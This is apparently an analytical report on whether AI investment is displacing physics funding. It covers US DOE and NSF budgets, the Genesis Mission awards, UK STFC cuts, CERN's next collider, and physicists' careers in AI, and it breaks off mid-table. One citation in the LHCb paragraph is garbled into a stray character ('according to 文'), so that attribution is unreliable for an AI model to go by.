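American science budgets involve several figures for the same year, so it is easy to mistake a proposed cut for an enacted one. Each year the president sends Congress a budget request, which Congress can ignore. Congress passes its own appropriations acts, which set how much each agency may spend in the fiscal year starting on 1 October. If it hasn't finished by then, it usually passes a stopgap law that continues the previous year's amounts for a few weeks or months. Agencies then divide the money among their programmes, within any limits Congress has set, and commit it to grants and contracts.

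A deep proposed cut may therefore never take effect, and a physicist may lose a grant even in a year when Congress gives the field record funding. American physicists have recently had reason to worry about both proposed cuts and lost grants.

### How the Department of Energy pays for physics

The Department of Energy provides about 85% of American funding for particle physics, which it calls high-energy physics, and over 95% for nuclear physics. These figures come from *High Energy and Nuclear Physics (HENP)*, a presentation by the official who runs both programmes (Rameika, 2026). Physicists in these fields have few other places to apply if the department turns them down.

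Each programme spends its money in three ways. Operations money keeps accelerators and detectors running, and project money builds new ones. Research money pays the scientists and students who design the experiments and analyse the results. Congress approved these amounts for 2026:

| | High-energy physics | Nuclear physics |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $1,235 million | $866 million |
| Operations | 32% | 57% |
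| Projects and construction | 33% | 20% |
| Research | 35% | 23% |

Research received about $431 million of the high-energy physics programme's funding, which supported 1,003 scientists with doctorates and 448 graduate students. Universities receive roughly 30% of the research money, or about $130 million, which is a tenth of the whole programme's funding.

Officials find it hard to cut operations or projects quickly. An accelerator that runs for half the year still needs most of its staff, and slowing a construction project usually makes it more expensive. The largest project, a $3.3 billion experiment that will send a beam of neutrinos from Fermilab in Illinois to detectors deep underground in South Dakota, will take until the 2030s to finish. Research grants come up for renewal every few years, so an official who needs money this year will be tempted to take it from grants. In nuclear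 physics, moving less than 8% of the total budget out of research would cut research funding by a third.

### What the president requested and what Congress did

President Trump asked Congress to cut both programmes in 2026 and again in 2027:

| Millions of dollars | 2025 enacted | 2026 request | 2026 enacted | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-energy physics | 1,225 | 1,113 | 1,235 | 1,120 |
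| Nuclear physics | 826 | 768 | 866 | About 790 |

For 2026, the Department of Energy requested cuts of 9% to high-energy physics and 7% to nuclear physics, according to its *FY 2026 Office of Science Budget in Brief*. Congress instead raised funding for nuclear physics by 5% and for high-energy physics by almost 1%. The high-energy increase partly reflects an accounting change. Rameika notes that from 2026 the high-energy programme absorbed the funds of a separate office for accelerator research, which had $27 million in 2025. If all of that money moved across, high-energy funding fell by about 1.3% on a like-for-like basis, before inflation.

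For 2027, Trump asked for $7.14 billion for the department's Office of Science, which contains both programmes. That would be a 13% cut (Zhang, 2026, *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research*). The two physics programmes would lose less, about 9% each. Biological and environmental research would lose 54%, mostly because the administration wants to stop funding climate science. Basic energy sciences, which covers chemistry and materials, would lose 20%.

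Nearly all of the cut to the two physics programmes would come from research. The Association of American Universities (AAU) estimates that research funding would fall by 34% for high-energy physics and 30% for nuclear physics. The U.S. Department of Energy requested $36 million more for high-energy physics construction but $151 million less for the programme's research and operations. If jobs fell in proportion to research funding, high-energy physics would lose about 340 of its 1,003 scientists and 150 of its 448 graduate students.

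AI did better than physics in this request, but not uniformly. The Office of Science's computing division, which runs its supercomputers, would lose only 1% overall, but AAU finds that the division's research funding would fall by 31%, about as much as funding for physics research. According to Zhang, the department said that consolidating core research would allow more investment in high-performance computing, quantum information and AI. This is the clearest documented link in the request between a cut and a gain for AI, but the money would come from mathematics and computer science rather than physics.

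Sparing the computing division would also have reduced funding for physics. The division's budget is a little over $1 billion. If it had taken the same 13% cut as the office as a whole, it would have lost about $125 million more, and the cuts to the other divisions could have been 1.7 percentage points smaller. For the two physics programmes, that would have reduced a proposed cut of about $190 million by about $36 million. On this rough calculation, displacement would account for less than a fifth of the proposed loss to physics, and general austerity for the rest.

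### The $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers

The same request included $1.2 billion for a new AI and quantum office, close to the $1.1 billion the Office of Science would lose. The House Science Committee described this as moving money from the Office of Science to the new office.

Other accounts contradict this. The money would come from unspent balances under the 2021 infrastructure act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026), an analysis for members of Congress. Zhang specifies that Congress had set these funds aside for hydrogen hubs, which are regional networks for making and using hydrogen fuel. The money would fund the operation of three AI supercomputers (Lux, Equinox and Solstice) at the Oak Ridge and Argonne national laboratories, upgrades to the laboratories' infrastructure, and some quantum computing. The administration wanted to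 take a further $3.5 billion from the same act for power stations.

Hydrogen is therefore the project that would lose money to AI here. The Office of Science might have lost funding even without the AI office, since Trump had already asked for a 14% cut to it in the previous year's request, before the AI office existed. A physicist could still fairly object that the administration could have used part of the $1.2 billion it found for supercomputers to avoid cutting research.

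Congress did not go along with the plan. The House bill would leave the AI office unfunded and raise the Office of Science's budget to $8.53 billion, $275 million more than in 2026. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that the Senate also turned down the $1.2 billion. The proposal has therefore cost physics no money, although laboratories may stop hiring while they wait for Congress to finish.

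### The Genesis Mission and its first awards

The Genesis Mission has had a more direct effect on physicists. The White House launched it by executive order in November 2025 and put the Department of Energy in charge. It aims to double the productivity of American science within a decade by connecting AI models, supercomputers and scientific data. The order compares it to the Manhattan Project. *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, published by IFP, a Washington think tank that wants the programme to succeed, objects that Genesis has 26 goals, while the Manhattan Project had one.

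In March 2026 the department invited proposals for $293.76 million in research funding, according to *The Genesis Mission*, a notice from NJIT to its researchers. Darío Gil, the under secretary for science, who runs the Genesis Mission, described it as the department's largest call for proposals ever, about two and a half times the size of the next largest (Axios, *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*, 2026).

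The department received more than 5,000 applications and chose 278 of them in July, or fewer than 6%, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026). The winning projects involve 142 universities, 157 companies and 16 of the department's 17 national laboratories, according to *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026), a newsletter from the American Institute of Physics. One award, for AI in nuclear energy, accounts for $60 million over three years, which leaves an average of about $0.8 million for each of the others.

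The larger totals for Genesis are harder to compare with physics grants. Federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, including over $1.5 billion that the Defense Department plans to spend over two years. Companies have promised $2.5 billion, but much of it is computing time and access to AI models. Google's contribution, for example, is $40 million in AI tokens and cloud credits, which a university group can use to analyse data but not to pay a graduate student.

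Physicists can benefit from the mission too. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2026) shows that the high-energy and nuclear physics programmes both helped to issue the call. The mission's challenges include unifying physics "from quarks to the cosmos" and improving particle accelerators. Rameika's presentation describes physicists preparing experimental data for training AI systems and building models that can represent the basic constituents of matter.

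Some of this work is physics that researchers would have done anyway, relabelled as part of Genesis. Particle physicists, for example, have used machine learning to sort collision data for many years. Other parts may pull physicists away from research they would have chosen. Cleaning up old data for use by AI models may help the field a good deal, but it doesn't produce new measurements.

### Did physics grants pay for Genesis?

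The most serious charge comes from the leaders of the American Physical Society's Division of Nuclear Physics, who wrote in spring 2026 to the congressional subcommittee that sets the department's budget. In their letter, *Support for research in nuclear physics*, they thank Congress for the highest nuclear physics budget in history, but report that researchers had recently learned to expect cuts of a third to most research budgets that same year. They warn that more than a third of university research groups would lose their funding.

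They blame two decisions. Congress had asked the department to prioritize running nuclear physics facilities, and they think officials interpreted this too broadly. Congress had also given Genesis no money of its own, so the department had to fund it from existing budgets.

In November, Gil rejected reports that his office was diverting research money to Genesis (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). He had a strong interest in denying it, since he was asking Congress to fund the mission. The nuclear physicists had an interest in blaming the new programme, because doing so might persuade Congress to protect their grants.

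The known facts partly support the physicists. AIP reports that more than $250 million for the first awards came from the department's own budget, not a separate appropriation. It is unclear how much of that money came from nuclear physics.

A rough calculation suggests that Genesis could not account for the whole cut. If the entire $293.76 million came from the Office of Science, with each programme paying in proportion to its budget, nuclear physics would pay about $31 million. A cut of a third to its research budget of about $199 million would be about $66 million, so Genesis would account for a little under half. The true figure could be lower, because five offices outside the Office of Science also took part in the call and some awards are spread over several years. It could be higher if the department asked nuclear physics for more than a proportional share.

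Something else must explain the remainder, and the obvious candidate is the cost of large machines. Operations and construction make up 77% of the nuclear physics budget. The department is building the Electron-Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory to study the inside of the proton, at an estimated cost of $1.7 billion to $2.8 billion. Physics budgets had also been tight before Genesis. Rameika and Mantica (2026) say in a March presentation, *High Energy and Nuclear Physics (HENP) 101*, that high-energy physics had been following the lower of its planned budget scenarios for the last couple of years.

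Gil and the physicists could also be describing the same spending differently. If a nuclear physicist loses an ordinary grant but wins a Genesis award for related work, the department can count the money as still supporting nuclear physics. A colleague who applied for one and was rejected would reasonably say that the money had gone to AI. With a success rate below 6%, many more physicists were probably rejected than funded. A list of which programme paid for each of the 278 awards, and what the winners worked on before, would settle most of the disagreement.

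On present evidence, this is the strongest American case of AI displacing fundamental physics, though only a partial one. Congress provided the money for nuclear physics, and the department had some freedom in how to use it. At least part of the money that research was expected to lose probably went to AI awards, and physicists got some of it back through those awards.

Asad Ramzanali, a White House science official under President Biden, argued in Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* that Genesis should be part of a larger federal research portfolio, not a substitute for other agencies' work. Gil appears to agree at least on the need for more money. He told Wilkinson that the mission was "limited by funding" and told Axios that Congress had to appropriate more for research. Genesis would threaten physics much less if Congress funded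 it separately.

### One office for two kinds of physics

In March 2026 the Department of Energy announced that it would merge its high-energy and nuclear physics offices. According to McKenzie (2026), in *DOE Reorganizes Office of Science*, the offices had been separate since the early 2000s and had made separate budget requests since the late 1970s. Officials cited "synergy" between the fields and said the wider reorganization would help the Office of Science meet its goals. McKenzie notes that the offices have different missions and cultures, which could make them hard to combine.

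Nuclear and high-energy physics overlap scientifically. Nuclear physicists study how quarks form protons, and both fields look for rare decays that might explain why matter outnumbers antimatter. Rameika, who previously ran only the high-energy office, now leads both offices. In May she was still presenting their budgets separately.

The merger is not a funding cut, and it had no stated connection to AI. Its main risk for physicists is that a future administration could combine the two budgets, which would make it harder to see when one field loses money to the other or when both lose it to something else. The budgets remain separate so far, so the merger is not evidence of displacement.

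As part of the reorganization, the department also replaced six advisory committees, each covering one area of science, with a single committee. It has asked that committee how the Office of Science should prioritize its resources to speed up the use of AI. When the committee ranks proposed new facilities, it must also consider how they would support Genesis and other priorities, including fusion, biotechnology and discovery science.

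If two proposed detectors are equally good for physics but one will produce data that suit AI training, the second question gives the committee a reason to prefer that one. Physics would be worse off if scientists had to change a design to compete, or if a better experiment were rejected. The decisions will take years to appear in a budget, and by then it may be hard to prove that AI changed the outcome.

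### The National Science Foundation's requests

NSF funds university research in almost every science, so AI and physics compete for its money more directly than they do at the Department of Energy. For 2027, Trump asked Congress to cut the agency's budget by 54%, according to APS News (2026), the American Physical Society's magazine. The request would cut mathematical and physical sciences, the directorate that includes physics, by 67%, and AI research by 32%.

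This plan would cut funding for both AI and physics, but it would cut physics much more deeply. The agency's ratio of AI funding to mathematics and physical sciences funding would roughly double.

About four-fifths of the proposed 67% cut to the physical sciences is general austerity, since they would still have lost 54% if the request had cut every field equally. Only the remaining 13 percentage points could come from the administration's preference for other fields, and AI is only one of those. Similarly, sparing the computing division could explain less than a fifth of the cut to physics in the Department of Energy's request.

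Congress had already refused a similar request for 2026 and given the agency about $8.75 billion. For 2027, the House would provide $7 billion, 20% less, according to *Appropriations Update*. Senators propose a modest increase instead (McKenzie, 2026, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*).

House members want to give the Department of Energy's science office more money than in 2026 and the department's AI office none, while cutting NSF by a fifth. This doesn't fit well with the view that AI explains what happens to physics funding. House members seem to be distinguishing between agencies, and perhaps between national laboratories and universities, more than between AI and physics.

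### The billion dollars NSF did not spend

NSF received its money for 2026 and then left a good part of it unspent. It ended the fiscal year on 30 September with more than $1 billion in hand, according to AIP's *The Week of Oct 5, 2026* (2026). The change from earlier years was large:

| Fiscal year | Research money committed | Number of awards |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | | 10,937 |
| 2025 | $8.3 billion | 8,647 |
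| 2026 | $6.4 billion | 6,218 |

NSF committed 23% less research money than in 2025. It made 28% fewer awards than in 2025 and 43% fewer than in 2024. The one-year drop of $1.9 billion is more than six times the Genesis call, though the drop covers all the sciences NSF funds. AIP's news service also reports that physics awards fell less than those in other fields of the same directorate.

Estimates of the unspent amount vary. *The New York Times* reported that NSF had withheld $1.4 billion in research funds, and in an August budget document, the White House expected NSF to carry $1.7 billion into 2027. Some carry-over is normal because agencies often have two years to spend research money, but NSF doesn't usually carry over this much.

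A spokesman told the *Times* that the agency had kept the funds to invest in priorities "aligned with broader administration initiatives". The agency did not cite a lack of good proposals. *Nature* had earlier reported that the agency was holding back about $1 billion for the Grand Research Challenges, a programme of the White House science office. If so, officials redirected money that scientists in many fields would normally have received, and it is wrong to describe this as general austerity.

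Whether AI displaced physics here depends on what the challenges fund. If most of the money goes to AI projects, this will be the largest American case of displacement so far. If the money reaches physicists a year late, they will have suffered a delay, but a graduate student whose supervisor loses a grant in 2026 may have left physics by the time the money returns.

Other agencies spent their budgets. The National Institutes of Health, for example, committed all of the roughly $34 billion it had for outside research in 2026, despite a slow start. Noam Ross, who helps run a project that tracks federal grants, told AIP that the difference shows how much depends on the conditions Congress writes into its spending laws. If he is right, physicists who want to protect their funding should pay as much attention to those conditions as to the total amount.

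### X-Labs and the physical sciences

A smaller dispute concerns X-Labs, a recently launched NSF programme. In June 2026, the agency reportedly cut a unit of its mathematical and physical sciences directorate by 30%, and some researchers suspected that it was using the money for X-Labs. This is plausible because the agency was setting aside funds for White House priorities at the time, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

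Even if the suspicion is correct, AI would be only an indirect cause. X-Labs fit a broader White House plan to change who does research. According to AIP, a July report by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, argued for shifting support from what he called "legacy institutions" to individual scientists, start-ups and independent research organizations. Kratsios gives AI as one of three reasons to redesign federal research funding, alongside global competition and large private investment. Under this plan, a university physics department could lose money to an independent laboratory that also does physics.

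That would mean fewer jobs and students for university physicists. The effect on physics as a field would depend largely on what the new laboratories worked on. This is therefore a case of possible displacement by a different kind of institution, and the evidence does not yet support calling it displacement by AI.

### The unfinished 2027 budget

Wilkinson reported on 23 November that Congress had not agreed on 2027 appropriations. A stopgap law was funding the Department of Energy and its laboratories at 2026 levels until midnight on 11 December. After their return, lawmakers would have less than two weeks to agree on full-year budgets or pass another stopgap.

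The Senate's draft would allow up to about $468 million for Genesis-related work across three Department of Energy offices. Physicists might welcome this limit on spending for the mission, but it doesn't by itself add money to anyone's budget. If senators expect the offices to pay for Genesis out of their ordinary funds, the limit would allow a larger diversion than the $294 million call of 2026. If senators provide additional money for it, the nuclear physicists will have much of what they asked for.

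Another stopgap would keep total physics funding at its 2026 level but might not protect research, since nuclear physicists' record budget came with a warning of cuts. It would also leave the department without the dedicated Genesis money that Gil wants. The deadline for winners of the first, smaller Genesis awards to apply for the next phase is 17 December, six days after the current stopgap expires.

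## United Kingdom: the physics cuts of 2026 and the AI budget

British physicists face cuts even though public spending on research is growing. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) received a record £38.6 billion for the four years from April 2026. Its yearly budget will approach £10 billion by 2029–30, compared with the £8.8 billion that DSIT, then the government's science department, allocated for 2025–26. General austerity therefore explains less of the cuts in Britain than in the United States, where the president asked Congress for deep cuts to most science.

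### The new budget categories

UKRI no longer publishes a total budget for each of its research councils. It now divides its money among four categories, which it calls buckets. UKRI's *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation* gives these figures:

| Millions of pounds | 2026–27 | 2029–30 | Change | Four-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity-driven research | 3,653 | 3,638 | −0.4% | 14,484 |
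| Government and societal priorities | 1,924 | 2,176 | +13% | 8,320 |
| Support for innovative companies | 1,638 | 1,945 | +19% | 7,366 |
| Shared needs, such as training and facilities | 2,004 | 2,227 | +11% | 8,416 |
| Total | 9,220 | 9,986 | +8% | 38,586 |
| AI, included in the second and third rows | 244 | 524 | +115% | 1,584 |

These are cash amounts. UKRI uses the Treasury's assumption that prices will rise by 1.88% a year, so curiosity-driven research would lose about 6% of its purchasing power over the period. Some of that loss is an accounting change, because UKRI will move some university funding into other categories in 2027–28.

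"Curiosity-driven" is also a broad label. About £8.9 billion of the £14.5 billion goes to English universities as block grants, and £3.3 billion pays for projects that researchers propose themselves. The Royal Astronomical Society's *Budget breakdown* cites an estimate that 8.8% of UKRI's money funds what most people would call curiosity-driven research.

AI gets only slightly more than life sciences, which receive £1.5 billion. Physicists may not get much of the AI money. For example, UKRI lists up to £137 million for AI-enabled scientific discovery, but that programme starts with new drugs and treatments.

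### From a warning of 30% to a cut of 2.7%

The Science and Technology Facilities Council (STFC) received a core budget of £842 million for 2029–30, only £7 million more than in 2025–26. STFC estimated that without action its costs would exceed its funding by £162 million by 2030. It planned to find about two-thirds of the savings internally. The remaining savings, roughly £54 million a year, were to come from particle physics, astronomy and nuclear physics (PPAN).

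On 28 January 2026, STFC's executive chair warned researchers that a sustainable PPAN budget was likely to be around 70% of its 2024–25 level (Dougherty, 2026, *To PPAN Community*). She asked each project how it would cope with level cash funding and with cuts of 20%, 40% and 60%, and at what point it would stop being viable. STFC had already cut new grants by 15% the year before. The STFC Advisory Panels (2026) replied that a reduction of about 30% would be a fundamental structural change.

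The plan that UKRI approved in July was much milder for PPAN. UKRI published STFC's costs before and after the savings:

| Millions of pounds | 2024–25 | 2025–26 | 2029–30 | Change since 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPAN | 206 | 199 | 193 | −2.7% |
| Large shared facilities | 182 | 183 | 156 | −15% |
| National laboratories and estates | 145 | 181 | 167 | −8% |
| International subscriptions and facilities | 335 | 295 | 350 | +19% |
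| Infrastructure projects with an end date | 124 | 143 | 35 | −75% |
| Other activities, less expected income | 47 | 31 | −24 | |
| Total | 1,040 | 1,031 | 877 | −15% |

UKRI does not mention any adjustment for inflation, and the figures for past years are actual costs, so the 2.7% is almost certainly a cut in cash terms. If prices rise by 1.88% a year, PPAN will lose about 10% of its purchasing power over the four years.

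The January and July percentages are also measured from different years. Measured from 2024–25, the July cut is about 6%. A budget at 70% of that year's level would have been about £144 million, so the plan leaves PPAN with nearly £50 million a year more than researchers had feared, assuming Dougherty and UKRI were counting the same spending.

STFC instead made deeper savings elsewhere. Spending on the national laboratories themselves will fall by 58%, while spending on buildings and land will rise by 27%, mainly for critical repairs. The ISIS neutron source will run for fewer hours, STFC will mothball the CLARA test accelerator, and the operating budget of the Boulby underground laboratory will fall by 40%. Hundreds of jobs will be cut, according to Times Higher Education's *Hundreds of science jobs cut as STFC unveils austerity plan*. UKRI is also providing £135 million of temporary support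 until March 2029.

### Why projects ended when the budget barely fell

STFC promised that its grants would keep funding the same number of postdoctoral researchers, with an allowance for inflation. Because its budget is shrinking in real terms, other spending has to fall by more, and much of the reduction fell on individual experiments. Nine existing projects will get no new money when their current grants end, and STFC rejected five proposed projects.

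The nine include the LHCb upgrade. Britain withdrew about £49 million from it and £58.8 million from the American Electron-Ion Collider, according to 文. It will keep paying its CERN subscription and its share of LHCb's running costs. But radiation will wear out the current detector by about 2033, and the experiment's leaders say LHCb could miss 80% of its potential data without the upgrade. Britain is the largest partner in LHCb, with a 20% stake, so other countries would struggle to replace its contribution.

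The Royal Astronomical Society points out that the promise to postdoctoral researchers fixes their number at its lowest since the 2008 financial crisis and excludes the many researchers whose jobs depend on project grants. In the society's survey of doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, conducted before the July plan, 80% said they were considering leaving the UK. Just 7% would recommend the country for a career in these fields, compared with 74% before January. Angry researchers were probably more likely to respond, but the survey suggests that the January warning did some damage even though most of the feared cut never came.

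### Rising costs or a choice?

Ian Chapman, UKRI's chief executive, says that STFC's problem is separate from the new categories and comes from energy prices and exchange rates. *What is happening with UKRI funding and the STFC cuts?* (Rathbone, 2026) reports that he told MPs in February that UKRI was not making cuts but reducing costs forecast to rise. UKRI would find £100 million of the £162 million by running its facilities more efficiently.

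The published costs support part of this account. STFC's spending rose by 27% between 2021–22 and 2025–26, before the new AI budget began. But UKRI also blames growth in STFC's own activities and workforce, which was a management decision rather than an outside shock. The 19% rise in international costs is partly due to its starting year, 2025–26, when payment schedules made those costs unusually low. Measured from 2024–25, the rise is about 4%.

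Daniel Rathbone, deputy executive director of the Campaign for Science and Engineering (CaSE), which lobbies for research funding, accepts that costs rose. He argues that UKRI could have covered them with extra money, alone or combined with savings, and that it strategically chose to put other spending first. In *Significant cuts following STFC prioritisation* (Rathbone, 2026), he wrote that nobody had yet satisfactorily explained why STFC's budget had to stay flat. He added that weaker facilities could harm the government's own priorities, since researchers use the Diamond Light Source, a powerful X-ray source, for work relevant to AI and quantum computing.

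The Institute of Physics similarly argues that Britain needs a healthy physics base as well as targeted investment in priority technologies. The Royal Astronomical Society goes further, saying that curiosity-driven research is losing purchasing power so that funding for the priority and company categories can rise.

UKRI could have afforded to close the gap. The £162 million gap is 1.6% of UKRI's planned budget for 2029–30 and about a fifth of the £766 million increase in its yearly budget after 2026–27. AI receives £280 million of that increase, more than a third. Chapman's explanation shows why STFC needed more money, but the critics are right that rising costs alone did not determine whether it received more.

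### How much of the loss is due to AI

The British case gives mixed answers to the four questions that help identify displacement. Total research funding and AI funding both rose. UKRI set the AI budget and STFC's flat budget in the same round of decisions, but no published document shows a transfer from one to the other. Some physics work will stop, including the LHCb upgrade. Dougherty suggested that PPAN researchers might win money from other UKRI categories, in which case some work could continue under a different name.

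If AI spending had grown by 8% after 2026–27, like UKRI's budget as a whole, it would have reached about £264 million in 2029–30, £260 million less than planned. By a rough calculation, spreading that £260 million evenly over everything else would have raised STFC's core budget by about £23 million, enough to cover a seventh of the gap. PPAN's share would have been about £5 million a year, close to the £6 million that the July plan takes away.

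This estimate could be too low, because AI may already have received a large increase in 2026–27. It could also be too high, because UKRI will spend some of the AI money on behalf of the government and may not have been free to use it for anything else. Without the AI programme, ministers might have given UKRI less in total, or UKRI might have put the money into quantum technologies or life sciences instead of physics.

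CaSE expects UKRI's total budget to be broadly flat after inflation in the later years of the period, while AI spending will still be rising quickly. As a result, the rest of UKRI's spending would lose about 1% of its purchasing power between 2027–28 and 2029–30. STFC faces its first two formal reviews in 2027 and 2028. If it misses its savings or income targets, it may have to close one of its large facilities.

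### Missing past figures

UKRI says nobody can directly compare the new allocations with its earlier budgets. Chapman told MPs that reworking the old accounts would take a lot of effort and expense, and that UKRI lacks the necessary data. But he said the overall split had hardly changed, with about half the money going to curiosity-driven research and a quarter each to government priorities and companies.

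The new figures roughly match that split if the shared category is left out. Curiosity-driven research gets 51% of the remainder in 2026–27 and 47% in 2029–30, though some of the decline comes from moving university funding between categories. Without comparable figures for earlier years, outsiders can't check whether the old split was the same.

They also can't tell how much AI spending increased when the new system began. If the research councils were already spending £200 million a year on AI, then most of the £244 million for 2026–27 is old spending under a new heading. If they were spending £50 million, UKRI found nearly £200 million more for AI in a single year, and other fields may have paid for it. The second situation would make a much stronger case for displacement. UKRI has published STFC's costs back to 2021–22, so it can reconstruct at least some of the history, and a similar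 table for AI would help settle the question.

### The campaign since July

Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July, after UKRI had approved the plan. In September he promised to save Jodrell Bank, an observatory near Manchester. Its future is in doubt because in 2028 STFC will stop its £2.8 million yearly grant to e-MERLIN, a network of seven radio telescopes. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026), in *A Reprieve for Jodrell Bank?*, warned that if STFC had to find the money within the same budget, it would cut something else. By October the University of Manchester was looking for other sources of income for the site, according to Times Higher Education's *Manchester seeks alternative Jodrell funds despite Burnham pledge* (2026).

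Brian Cox, a physicist and broadcaster, and Steve Rotheram, the mayor of the Liverpool City Region, joined calls for the chancellor to reverse the cuts before the Budget of 28 October (Times Higher Education, *Burnham ally urges chancellor to reverse physics cuts*, 2026). The LHCb decision still stood two weeks after the Budget, when Politzer and Parisi criticized it.

Prospect, a union that represents STFC staff, then told Chapman that it had "lost confidence" in him (Salmon 2026: *Trade union has “lost confidence” in UKRI chief executive*). The union wants a full assessment of the economic impact of the cuts. UKRI's chair and the science minister, Chris McDonald, backed Chapman, and McDonald called UKRI's reorganization "essential". By late November the government had given no sign of changing the plan.

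### Paying for CERN's next collider

CERN's plans for a new collider show some money moving from technology to physics. In May 2026 the CERN Council agreed to pursue the Future Circular Collider, which would cost 15.3 billion Swiss francs (about $19 billion), and gave CERN until the end of 2028 to find the money, according to Physics Today's *If CERN can come up with the requisite billions* (2026). CERN's ordinary budget can't cover the full cost, and Physics World reported in January that member states were likely to pay at least two-thirds of the construction cost. CERN has also secured pledges of about $1 billion, the first private gifts to one of its flagship projects, from the Breakthrough Prize Foundation, the entrepreneurs John Elkann and Xavier Niel, and a fund set up by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy. Mark Zuckerberg and Google co-founder Sergey Brin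 supplied some of the foundation's money, according to heise online's *Gigantic LHC successor*, so fortunes from two of the biggest investors in AI are helping to pay for particle physics. But the pledges cover only about 5% of the cost, and Germany, CERN's largest funder, has doubted that the project is affordable. WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026) attributes the pressure on European budgets to ageing populations, defence spending and the economic effects of international conflicts. If CERN can't raise enough, physicists' second choice is a reduced version that would save about 15%.

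## Physicists and supercomputers moving to machine learning

Physics can lose people and chips to AI even when its budget stays the same, because AI companies hire people with the same skills and buy the same kinds of chips. The best evidence on people comes from surveys of new graduates, which began long before the AI boom and so show what physicists did before it.

### Where new physics PhDs go

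American universities award about 1,900 physics doctorates a year. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) contacts each class the following winter to ask what its members are doing. Pold and Mulvey (2016), in *Physics Doctorates Initial Employment*, reported on the classes of 2013 and 2014, and Richard Fitzgerald (2024), in *Careers by the numbers*, gave similar figures for 2021 and 2022:

| | Classes of 2013–14 | Classes of 2021–22 |
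|---|---|---|
| Universities and colleges | 52% | 46% |
| Private sector | 31% | 34% |
| Government, including national laboratories | 14% | 16% |
| Permanent jobs that were in the private sector | 70% | 73% |
| Permanent jobs that were outside physics | 62% | 63% |

The first three rows cover everyone with a job in the United States. The last two cover only jobs with no set end date, so they leave out postdocs, the temporary research posts that about half of new PhDs take first.

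Companies' share of new PhDs rose by only three percentage points in eight years, and the share of permanent jobs outside physics hardly changed. Physicists were leaving the field in large numbers well before chatbot jobs existed. But OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until November 2022, so the table shows little of the AI boom itself.

Computing was already a common destination for new physics PhDs. Among those from the classes of 2016 to 2020 who took permanent jobs, 17% went into computer software or hardware and 13% into data science, according to Farooq (2024), *Physics Careers & Navigating Your Path*. Only 19% worked in physics. Since a little over 40% of new PhDs take permanent jobs, roughly one in eight went straight into computing or data science.

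Almost one in five physics PhDs who entered the workforce in 2024 worked on developing AI, according to APS News' *AIP report* (2025). The figure is based on answers from 263 PhDs in *AI Use Among Physics Degree Recipients* (Mulvey, 2025), so chance could have moved it by about five percentage points either way. The share who left physics for AI must be smaller, because the figure includes people who still do physics. One postdoc, for example, was building AI models to estimate the distances to galaxies, and another was using them to speed up particle physics.

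These surveys miss people who leave later. A cosmologist who spends four years as a postdoc and then joins an AI company counts as an academic. AIP's *Physics PhDs Ten Years Later* (2018) found that about 90% of people whose first job was in industry or academia were still in the same sector 10 to 15 years after their doctorates. But AIP defined the first job as the one after any postdocs, so the study misses people who leave at the end of a postdoc, when many have to choose. Academics were also more likely to respond, and the participants had earned their doctorates by 2001. Farooq, using National Science Foundation data from 2001 to 2013, reports that many physicists switch sectors and that over half end up in private companies.

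AIP (2026) plans to publish reports on people three to seven years after their doctorates, which should show more about departures during the boom. Even those reports may not show departures from fundamental physics specifically. The first-job figures combine particle theorists with semiconductor researchers, who have always had more employers to choose from.

### What companies offer

Private companies pay new physicists about twice as much as universities do. Sigma Pi Sigma, the American physics honour society, gives a median starting salary of $125,000 for permanent private-sector jobs and $66,000 for academic ones. These figures appear to describe the classes of 2021 and 2022. The private-sector median was $99,000 for 2013–14, so it rose by about 26% over eight years, barely more than the rise of about 25% in American consumer prices. The surveys are too early to show whether AI spending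 has since raised physicists' pay, as Goolsbee found that defence spending once did.

The pay gap is mainly between universities and other employers. Gary (2025), in *Business, STEM jobs offer strong starting salaries to new physics PhDs*, reports median starting salaries of at least $115,000 in software, data science, engineering and permanent physics jobs. A physicist who finds a permanent physics job outside a university may lose little pay by staying in physics.

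The evidence that AI companies are drawing people out of universities is about AI researchers. Schneier on Security cites a study that used nearly seven million papers to model who moves to industry. Highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move in the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. This compares two extreme groups, so the numbers moving could still be small. For example, if one in 5,000 of the veterans left each year, one in 50 of the highly cited younger researchers would.

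Some physicists have moved to machine learning. Jared Kaplan, a theoretical physicist at Johns Hopkins University, co-founded Anthropic after helping to show that language models improve predictably as their size, data and computing power increase. Igor Babuschkin worked on the Large Hadron Collider as a student and later co-founded xAI. He moved to AI partly because discoveries in physics were becoming more expensive. When he left xAI in 2025, he recalled seeing that finding new physics required ever larger colliders and wondering whether superintelligence might be a better way to do it.

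A few well-known careers can't show how many physicists have left or how much their leaving hurt physics. Universities have far more applicants than posts. Farooq counts 556 new physics faculty hires, including temporary ones, against roughly 1,600 PhDs looking for work each year. In *Where do new PhDs work?*, Mulvey (2020) found that about 60% of new PhDs in postdocs and other temporary jobs wanted to stay in academia, and he expected too few openings for them. When one candidate leaves for AI, another usually takes the post, so physics loses only the difference between what the two would have contributed.

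Research on mathematicians supports this reasoning. After the Soviet Union collapsed, many of its mathematicians moved to the United States. The economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran found in 2012 that Americans working on similar problems then published less, and that total output did not clearly rise. The number of posts seems to have limited how much mathematics people did. If physics works the same way, losing applicants does less damage than losing posts. The damage could still be large if AI companies hire the very best physicists, or those who write fast software for detectors, since universities may find them hard to replace.

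### Lost grants and departures abroad

Evidence that people are being pushed out of American science is more direct. In summer 2026, AIP and 11 scientific societies asked members whether changes in federal policy or funding since January 2025 had affected their work. Owens, White and Chu (2026), in *Findings from the 2026 Cross-Society Survey*, report these answers from 2,185 people, who could choose more than one:

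| Effect on employment or work | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| No impact | 61% |
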